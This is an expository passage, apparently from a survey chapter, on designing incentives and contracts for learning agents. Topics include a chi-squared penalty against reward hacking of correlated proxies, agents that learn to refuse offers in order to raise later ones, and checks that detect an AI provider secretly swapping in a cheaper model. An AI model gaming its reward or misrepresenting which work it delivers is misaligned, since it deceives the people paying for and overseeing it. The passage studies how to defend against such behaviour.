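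They proved that removing the duplicates leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, so the best robust policy stays the same. The theorem assumes that shaping adds nothing to the total return, which requires a potential of zero in the starting state. Without this condition, the choice of zero point again affects the worst-case return. If the rewards (0, 1) became (−1, 0) with no compensating change elsewhere, the first button's worst return would fall from 0 to −1. In the practical version, a term in the training loss encourages the condition but doesn't guarantee it.

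That version trains a second network to find the potential-based part of the reward, subtracts it, and trains the agent on the rest with an ordinary entropy or KL penalty. Liu and colleagues tested it on five simulated robot control tasks, two Atari games and a simulated robot hand. When the reward was correct, agents trained this way received more reward on all eight tasks than agents trained with the same penalty alone. Subtracting a potential-based reward should not change the best policy, so the improvement probably comes from easier learning rather than greater caution.

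For four of the robot tasks, they also trained agents on a faulty reward. They added a random bonus, with an average of up to 3, to every step whose reward was zero or negative, so agents could earn a positive reward by moving backward. They then scored the agents on the original reward. The table gives average returns with the entropy penalty.

| Task | Penalty alone, correct reward | Penalty alone, shift of 3 | Duplicates removed, correct reward | Duplicates removed, shift of 3 |
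|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 1,187 | 3,215 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | −260 | 3,386 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | −314 | 1,626 | −138 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 379 | 506 | 446 |

Removing duplicates cut the loss on Hopper from 59 to 29 percent, but both methods failed on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. In separate runs with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, Walker2d's return under the same shift stayed positive, at 525 with the penalty alone and 734 with duplicates also removed. That penalty is nearly the same as the entropy bonus, but its coefficients were 10 to 200 times larger, so the size of the penalty may have mattered more on Walker2d than removing duplicates.

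### Staying close to a trusted policy

A penalty can also limit the damage from a proxy that is only correlated with the principal's aim. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) measures this correlation over the states and actions that a trusted policy visits. It says reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

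To see how a penalty prevents this, measure both rewards in standard deviations over the trusted policy's visits, and call their correlation r. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, plus an error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). A new policy can raise its proxy reward by going where the error is high. The χ² divergence limits how much it can gain this way:

χ² = Σ (μ(s,a) − μ₀(s,a))²/μ₀(s,a)

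Here μ₀(s,a) is the share of the trusted policy's time spent taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and μ(s,a) is the same share for the new policy. The average error can rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1 standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations when χ² is 1. Once χ² passes 2.8, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. Raising the share of time spent in a rare situation from 1 to 11 percent adds about 1 to χ². The penalty is therefore heavy in situations the trusted policy seldom encountered, where errors in the proxy are easy to miss.

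A penalty on visits also differs from the usual penalty on actions. A single different turn at a junction can take a car to streets it has never driven on, even if it makes all its other choices as before. In tests on tasks from Pan and colleagues, penalties on visits led to more true reward than penalties on actions in every environment. Action penalties were sometimes hard to tune to prevent hacking while still allowing real improvement.

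The correlation holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. If a shift changes how the proxy relates to the true reward, even in the states the trusted policy usually visits, the principal needs to measure the true reward again to know how much protection is left.

### Paying a fixed share of output

The methods above assume that the designer knows what the agent can do. Carroll showed in 2015 that if the designer knows only some of the agent's options, the contract that is best for the designer in the worst case pays the agent a fixed share of output, which economists call a linear contract. In his model, the agent maximises its average pay minus its costs, and the designer cannot fine the agent.

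Suppose the principal knows of one method, which always produces 16 and costs the agent 4. If the agent gets half of the output, it earns 8 − 4 = 4 with this method. The agent will switch to an unknown method only if that earns it at least 4, so the new method must produce at least 8 on average. The principal gets the other half, which is also at least 4.

For any share α, known output Y and cost c, the same reasoning guarantees the principal

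(1 − α)(Y − c/α)

The guarantee is largest when α = √(c/Y), which is one half in the example. A share of one quarter would just cover the agent's cost, but it would reduce the guarantee to zero.

A bonus can look as good as a share until a new option appears. If the principal pays 8 for any output of at least 10, the known method again earns the agent 4 and leaves the principal with 8. But the agent might discover a free method that produces exactly 10 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent would switch, leaving the principal with just over 1 on average.

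To see why no other contract beats a share, let w(y) be any contract's pay for output y. Suppose that the known methods can earn the agent v after costs, and that the contract guarantees the principal g. The principal knows only that the agent's pay will average at least v. Plot every possible output as a point, with the agent's pay on the horizontal axis and the principal's remainder on the vertical axis. An unknown method could produce any mixture of these outputs, so the guarantee can hold only if some straight line through (v, g) has no points below it:

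y − w(y) ≥ g + b(w(y) − v), with b ≥ 0

Suppose the principal raises the pay for each output until the two sides are equal, which makes the agent's pay a straight line in y. The known methods earn the agent at least as much as before, so its pay still averages at least v, and the equation still guarantees the principal g. Any fixed payment doesn't affect the agent's choice, so the principal can drop it and pay only a share of output.

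The result holds when a shift gives the agent new options, as long as the old method stays available with the same output and cost. If building work closes the only route the principal knew about, the guarantee no longer holds. The principal must also be able to measure the output it cares about, because if the agent receives a share of a proxy instead, the guarantee applies only to the proxy.

### How wide to make the set

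A set that includes too many possibilities can lead to inaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, because it might be harmful, and they suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases. Similarly, if the warehouse owner's set includes a collapse of the shelves in either aisle, the robust plan may be to leave the robot parked.

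A set that is too narrow misses the real shift. If the owner considers breakage probabilities only up to 0.12, the robust plan is to use the fast aisle, which loses 3 per trip if the true probability is 0.3. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), guarantees meant to hold everywhere can also fail badly after a shift, while ruling out mechanisms that work well on realistic data.

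An incomplete search for the worst case can also make a plan look safer than it is. An and Du describe auctions run by neural networks that designers train to limit how much a bidder could gain by lying. If the search for profitable lies is weak, the auction appears incentive-compatible until a stronger search finds such a lie.

A worst-case guarantee may disappear just outside the set of probability distributions it was designed for, even if that set was well chosen. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, call a guarantee robust only if it still approximately holds for distributions close to those in the set. They show that many worst-case mechanisms in economics fail this test, often because their designers fitted them to an extreme and unrealistically simple worst case.

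A guarantee can fail by a wide margin when conditions are only slightly outside the set it covers. In the job from the section on contracts, effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose success is worth 10 to the principal, whose set covers every case where effort succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. Paying 2.5 for success then guarantees the principal an average of 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. But if effort succeeds only 79 percent of the time, it raises the agent's average pay by 0.975, less than its cost. The agent stops trying, and the principal's average falls to 0.4 × 7.5 = 3.

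Ball and Kattwinkel propose enlarging the set slightly to include nearby cases, then choosing the best plan for the larger set. In the example, a payment of 2.6 keeps the agent working at 79 percent and gives the principal 5.85. At 80 percent the principal gets 5.92, which is 0.08 less than it would get without the protection.

Some mechanisms pass the test without this change because small shifts change behaviour only slightly. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) studies contests in which both effort and luck affect who wins the prizes. For fixed prizes, equilibrium effort is bounded and changes continuously with the distribution of luck, so the guaranteed level of effort does not drop sharply when the distribution moves slightly outside the set.

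## Adjusting incentives while the agents learn

A worst-case design has to work without revision. A principal that can keep watching the agents can instead change the incentive when their behaviour stops serving its aim. A self-updating shadow price does this simply, by rising whenever agents exceed a limit. But it reacts only to what the agents have just done, and a principal with a broader aim also needs to predict what they will learn to do next.

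Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as one optimisation inside another. In the inner loop, each agent changes its policy to earn more under the current incentive. In the outer loop, the principal changes the incentive to get a better result for what it pays. If η is the incentive and θ(η) stands for the policies the agents learn under it, the principal's problem is

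max over η of W(θ(η)) − C(η, θ(η))

Here W is the value of the agents' behaviour to the principal and C is the cost of the payments. Ideally, the principal would set an incentive, wait for the agents to finish learning and measure the result before changing the incentive. If the agents need 10,000 episodes to settle after each change and the principal needs 1,000 changes, this takes 10 million episodes. Practical methods therefore change the incentive while the agents are still learning, so the behaviour the principal measures partly reflects earlier incentives.

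### The Lucas critique

Agents' past responses to one incentive can also fail to predict their responses to a new one. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued, in what economists call the Lucas critique, that models fitted to people's past behaviour cannot reliably predict the effects of a new policy, because people's decision rules depend on the policy they expect.

Suppose each robot in a warehouse uses 10 units of power a day and has a battery that can hold one extra day's supply. Power normally costs 4 per unit. To test a lower price, the owner announces a one-day discount to 3. Every robot buys 20 units that day and none the next. If the owner looks only at the day of the discount, they will conclude that cutting the price by 1 doubles demand. But when they make the cut permanent, the robots go back to buying 10 units a day, because they no longer gain by stocking up.

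The owner could have predicted this from how much power the robots need and how much they can store, neither of which depends on the pricing policy. With learning agents, the owner would also have to know how they learn. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a government that uses simulated consumers to design a green tax. If the simulated consumers change their habits much faster than real ones do, a tax that works in the simulation may be too weak in practice.

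### Training a principal on many learners

MERMAIDE is a method for training a principal to handle unfamiliar learners. In the main experiments, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and has to learn their different average rewards by trying them. The principal prefers an action that is not the agent's favourite. On each step, the principal can do nothing, or it can raise the reward for its preferred action by 0.5 or 1 and lower the reward for every other action by the same amount. It sees the agent's choices but not its rewards or learning rule.

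The method has three parts:

1. A world model, which is a neural network with a memory, predicts the agent's next action from its previous action and the principal's previous intervention.
2. An intervention policy, which is a second network, uses this prediction to decide whether and how strongly to intervene.
3. Meta-learning finds a good starting point for the second network. For each training agent, the system copies the intervention policy, lets the copy adapt over practice episodes, and scores it on another episode. It then changes the original so that its adapted copies will score higher.

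In testing, the principal meets a new agent, adapts its intervention policy after one episode of 200 steps, and is scored on a second episode. Its score rises by 1 for each step on which the agent picks the preferred action, and falls with each intervention by an amount that depends on the intervention's size.

Banerjee and colleagues used two learning rules for the agents. A UCB learner (for "upper confidence bound") adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, so it explores mostly at the start. An ε-greedy learner picks a random action with a fixed probability ε on every step. For each rule, they trained the principal on agents that explored little and tested it on agents that explored by different amounts. The last column of the table gives the score of an unrealistic rule that is given the agent's next action in advance and intervenes only when that action is wrong.

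| Test agents | No intervention | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MERMAIDE | Next action known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, as in training | 3 | 119 | 154 | 173 |
| UCB, most exploratory | 12 | 77 | 87 | 126 |
| ε-greedy, as in training (ε = 0.1) | 3 | 115 | 138 | 156 |
| ε-greedy, most exploratory (ε = 0.5) | 11 | 22 | 37 | 62 |

Part of the fall in scores was unavoidable, since no incentive stops an ε-greedy agent from making random choices. But MERMAIDE also fell further behind the rule that knew the next action, from 89 to 69 percent of that rule's score with UCB learners and from 88 to 60 percent with ε-greedy ones.

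The 37 in the last row is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the training with three other random seeds and reported a score of 133 for ε-greedy agents at every level of exploration. They attribute the difference to these agents' randomness. But an agent that chooses at random half the time can pick the preferred action on only about 110 of 200 steps on average, so a score of 133 at ε = 0.5 looks like an error. The scores for UCB learners changed much less, to 144 and 81.

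Scores were lower still when the test agents used a different learning rule from the training agents. A principal trained on UCB learners and given no practice episode scored 103 on ε-greedy agents at ε = 0.1, then 67, 30 and 8 as ε rose to 0.4. At ε = 0.4 it would have scored 9 by never intervening. A version with the world model but without meta-learning did better at 0.3 and 0.4, so meta-learning made the principal worse with the least familiar agents. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that a principal transfers well from more random learners to less random ones, which suggests training it on agents that are harder to predict than those it is likely to face.

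The timing of an intervention matters as well as its size. In one case, a UCB learner's favourite action was worth 0.83 and its principal preferred one worth 0.59. Intervening on the first 20 steps worked better than spreading 20 interventions over the episode. When the two actions were worth 0.93 and 0.02, early interventions still scored higher, but after they stopped, the agent discovered its own favourite action and abandoned the principal's.

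These tests restart the agent from scratch after the practice episode. A government cannot do this with taxpayers, who will remember the first tax when it introduces the second.

### When the effect comes after the episode

The agents in the MERMAIDE tests learn during each episode, so the principal can see some of the effect of its interventions before the episode ends. Many other learners update their policies only between episodes. With these learners, a principal trained on the results of single episodes sees the cost of a payment but misses its effect on what the agents learn, which appears only in later episodes.

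Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with a game called Escape Room. In one version, five agents can each earn 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if two of them pull a lever, and each of those two loses 1. A designer can offer a reward of up to 2 for each action. Its best option is to give two agents slightly more than 1 each for pulling the lever, which leaves a net total of about 26.

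Suppose an agent pulls the lever half the time, and each pull is worth 10 to the group. A payment of 1 per pull just covers the agent's cost, so the agent doesn't learn to pull more often. Raising the payment to 2 costs the designer an extra 0.5 on average in the current episode. With a step size of 1, the agent's next update raises its chance of pulling from 50 to 56 percent. This is worth about 0.6 to the group in the next episode, and later updates add more. But in the episode where the designer raises the payment, the only visible change is the extra 0.5 spent.

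Designers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded at this game in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed that Yang and colleagues had used to tune the settings. Their method lets the agents update their policies and play again, then calculates how the incentive changed the updates and how the updates changed the result of the second round. It reached the best possible total. For this calculation, the designer needs access to the agents' internal parameters or a model of each agent learned by imitating its behaviour.

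### The AI Economist

In 2020, Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced the AI Economist, which applied the two loops to taxation. In their simulated economy, agents with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses to earn coins. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner learns by ordinary reinforcement learning at the same time as the agents, and aims to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. Zheng and colleagues reported that its taxes scored 16 percent higher on this measure than standard schedules, including one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When they tried a learned schedule on people recruited online, it did only about as well as Saez's formula.

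Each new tax schedule changes the environment for the taxpayers, and their response changes it for the planner. To keep training stable, Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes and then gradually raised the maximum tax rate. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the core of the system on a smaller map and trained it in the same two stages. Their version reached high welfare for a time but, unlike the original, ended below a fixed schedule based on US federal tax rates. They suspect that introducing the planner in the second stage disrupted the agents' learning. Their result is weak evidence against the original system because they had only four runs per method and had to work from its published description.

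Their own method did better than both the federal rates and the rebuilt planner, without using the two stages. It raised taxes on the lowest incomes and generally did not set much higher rates for the highest. This reduced equality but increased building and trade, and even the less skilled agents had higher incomes than under the federal rates.

In one of its two-stage runs, the agents' delayed response to taxes misled the planner. Early in training, the planner found taxes that left all the agents with nearly equal incomes, and measured welfare peaked. The agents then learned that extra work earned them little, and productivity fell to its lowest point about 7,600 episodes later. For example, if the planner's score is productivity times equality, a productivity of 100 and an equality of 0.5 give a score of 50. Raising equality to 0.9 lifts the score to 90 until the agents respond, but if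 productivity then drops to 40, the score falls to 36. The planner in the experiment revised its taxes and productivity recovered, but a government that fixed its policy at the peak would have kept the taxes that caused the drop in productivity.

### Steering many learners with small payments

Sometimes agents need help only to reach an outcome, which they then maintain without payment. Suppose two robots can lift a crate together, which earns each of them 1, or carry small parcels separately, which earns each of them 0.5. A robot that tries to lift the crate alone earns nothing. Lifting together and carrying parcels separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither robot gains by switching alone. Robots that start with parcels may therefore never move to the better equilibrium.

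*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) shows how a principal can use payments to move learning agents to an equilibrium it has chosen. It assumes that the principal knows the game and that the agents have no regret in the long run, meaning that the average amount an agent loses by not having played the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks towards zero. The principal pays an agent a small amount α for choosing its target action, plus 1 if some other agent does not choose its own. The table shows a robot's total earnings when α is 0.1.

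| | Other robot lifts | Other robot carries |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 = 1.1 |
| Carry | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lifting is now better whatever the other robot does, so both robots learn to lift. Once they do, the principal no longer has to pay the extra 1. The same rule works in any game where all agents choose at once and earnings lie between 0 and 1. If the others choose their target actions, an agent already does best by choosing its own, and α breaks any tie. If they don't, the payment of 1 + α is more than the agent could lose by choosing its target action.

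The principal can make α smaller if it has more rounds. Suppose each robot's average regret after T rounds is 1/√T. Each wrong choice adds at least α to its total regret, so it chooses wrongly in at most a fraction 1/(α√T) of the rounds. The average payment to each robot is therefore at most α + 1/(α√T), and this bound is smallest at α = T^(−1/4). With that α, after 10,000 rounds at most 10 percent of choices are wrong and the average payment is at most 0.2. After 100 million rounds, these limits fall to 1 percent and 0.02.

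The average payment per round can approach zero, but Zhang and colleagues proved that the total payment cannot have a fixed limit. With such a limit, agents could collect all the money in a finite number of rounds, play the old equilibrium in the remaining rounds, and still meet the no-regret condition.

The payments also depend on the game staying the same. If the crate becomes worth only 0.3 to each robot, a robot whose partner lifts earns 0.4 by lifting and 0.5 by carrying parcels. But a robot whose partner carries parcels still earns 1.1 by trying to lift the crate alone. The robots can settle into a pattern where one carries parcels and the principal pays the other 1.1 per round for failed attempts to lift the crate.

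### What the principal cannot see

In a game with several moves, the principal may see only the moves that agents actually make, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues proved that steering can then be impossible if each payment has a fixed limit.

Their proof uses a game with n hunters, each of whom chooses between stag and hare. Each round has n + 1 equally likely cases. Each hunter hunts alone in one of these cases, earning 1/2 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. In the remaining case, the hunters choose in turn, starting with a random one. If all choose stag, each earns 1, but as soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody earns anything. The hunters don't know which case they are in. They all do best if everyone chooses stag, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

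Suppose all the hunters choose hare. A hunter who switches to stag gives up 1/2 whenever he hunts alone. The principal could pay him 1/2 for choosing stag when he hunts alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched, because the hunters can return to hare as soon as the payments stop. The principal can otherwise see him choose stag only when he starts the group hunt and the next hunter ends it. Paying for this costs nothing once everyone chooses stag, because the next hunter no longer ends the hunt. But he starts the group hunt only 1/n as often as he hunts alone, so the payment has to be at least n/2. With 100 hunters, that is at least 50 for a single move in a game where nobody can otherwise earn more than 1.

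Any fixed limit on payments is therefore too low if there are enough hunters. Steering becomes possible again if the limit can grow with the number of rounds, T. The principal pays everyone a small amount when all agents follow the plan, and pays a large amount to those who followed it when somebody else did not. The average payment still approaches zero, but only in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

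### Paying to find the right payment

Zhang and colleagues' principal knows what every outcome is worth to every agent. A principal without this knowledge has to experiment with payments, and it loses something when a payment is too low or too high. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) study a principal that sees an agent's choices but not its rewards, while the agent is still learning those rewards itself. Examples include a utility that buys stored power from an operator of home batteries, and a clinic that pays patients to take their medicine.

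Suppose a robot values the east route at 0.6 and the west route at 0.4, and the principal wants it to go west. Any payment above 0.2 is enough. If a few good trips raise the robot's estimate for the west to 0.5, a payment just above 0.1 is enough. If a few bad trips lower it to 0.3, a payment just above 0.2 no longer works. The principal has to keep adjusting the payment because the trips it pays for change the robot's estimates. If the robot also explores at random, the principal can mistake a random trip for a response to its offer.

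In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, Liu and Ratliff (2025) give methods that limit the principal's total loss from this search, compared with a principal that always knows the right payment. The table shows how these limits grow with the number of rounds T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Agent | Growth of the total loss | At 1 million rounds |
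|---|---|---|
| Always takes the option that looks best | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Also explores, less often over time | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

An earlier bound by Dogan and colleagues grew as T^(11/12), or about 316,000 at a million rounds, for an agent that explored but otherwise chose the option that was truly best. Liu and Ratliff reduced it to about T^(1/2) for the same kind of agent. In all these results, the agents' average rewards stay the same. If the environment changes, the principal may have to pay for another search.

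### Agents that hold out for more

A principal that raises its offer after a refusal gives the agent a reason to refuse. Suppose a robot can make one trip per round and benefits from any payment above 0.2 per trip. The principal first offers 0.3, raises the offer by 0.1 after each refusal, and keeps paying whatever amount the robot accepts. If the robot accepts 0.3 at once, it gains 0.1 per round, or 10 over 100 rounds. If it refuses 0.3 and 0.4 and then accepts 0.5, it gains 0.3 in each of the remaining 98 rounds, or 29.4 in total.

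In economics, an information rent is what an agent can earn because the principal does not know its preferences. Liu and Ratliff's agent cannot increase this rent by refusing offers, because it always takes the option that currently looks best. Dogan and colleagues likewise assume that the agent does not try to learn how the principal sets offers. Banerjee and colleagues leave for future work the case where agents adapt against the principal's policy. The published guarantees and test scores therefore provide little evidence about how these methods would work on an agent that has learned to refuse offers in order to get better ones.

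An agent can learn to refuse offers in order to raise later ones without understanding the principal. If it trains over a long enough period, refusals that lead to higher offers earn it more, so training reinforces them. Setting the agent's discount factor to zero may not prevent this, because Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed that some training methods still produce agents that give up present reward. The principal could instead base each agent's offer on how similar agents responded. An agent would then gain nothing by refusing alone, but the agents could still gain if they all refused.

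### Contracts that decide when to check

Better evidence about the agent's work can also reduce what the principal has to pay. Companies that buy answers from an AI provider usually cannot see which model produced them, so the provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, design contracts in which the buyer first makes a cheap check and uses the result to decide whether to pay for a better one. Only the checking adapts, while the payment rule stays fixed.

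They tested this on data from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts for comparing language models. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for a long answer without checking it further, but sent short answers for comparison and paid $0.47 for those that won. This made GPT-4o the provider's best choice and left the buyer with an average of $1.00, 14 percent more than under the best contract without adaptive checking.

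A second experiment used pass rates from SWE-Bench, which measures how well models fix real software bugs. As tests became more expensive, the best contract switched from running extra tests after a perfect first round to running them after a complete failure, and then to running none. The most economical design had 3 tests in the first round and 17 in the second.

Checking at random can reduce the cost further, but it leads to the same extreme as Becker's rare, large fines. Suppose a provider needs an average payment of 1 for good work, and each check costs the buyer 0.5. Checking every answer and paying 1 for good ones costs 1.5 on average. Checking one in ten and paying 10 costs 1.05, and checking one in a thousand and paying 1,000 costs 1.0005. The buyer can always save more by checking less often, so there is no best contract, and a provider that learns from its earnings would almost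 never be paid. Saig and colleagues proved that a best contract does exist if a check can only lower the payment, or if the buyer cannot commit in advance to how often it will check.

The payments in the AlpacaEval contract depend on how the three models behaved when Saig and colleagues measured them. GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so fewer of its answers qualified for the $0.47 payment. A provider that learned to make it answer briefly could collect that payment more often, and the buyer would have to measure the models again and recalculate the payments. This calculation is fast with few models, but in general even finding a contract close to the best one is NP-hard.
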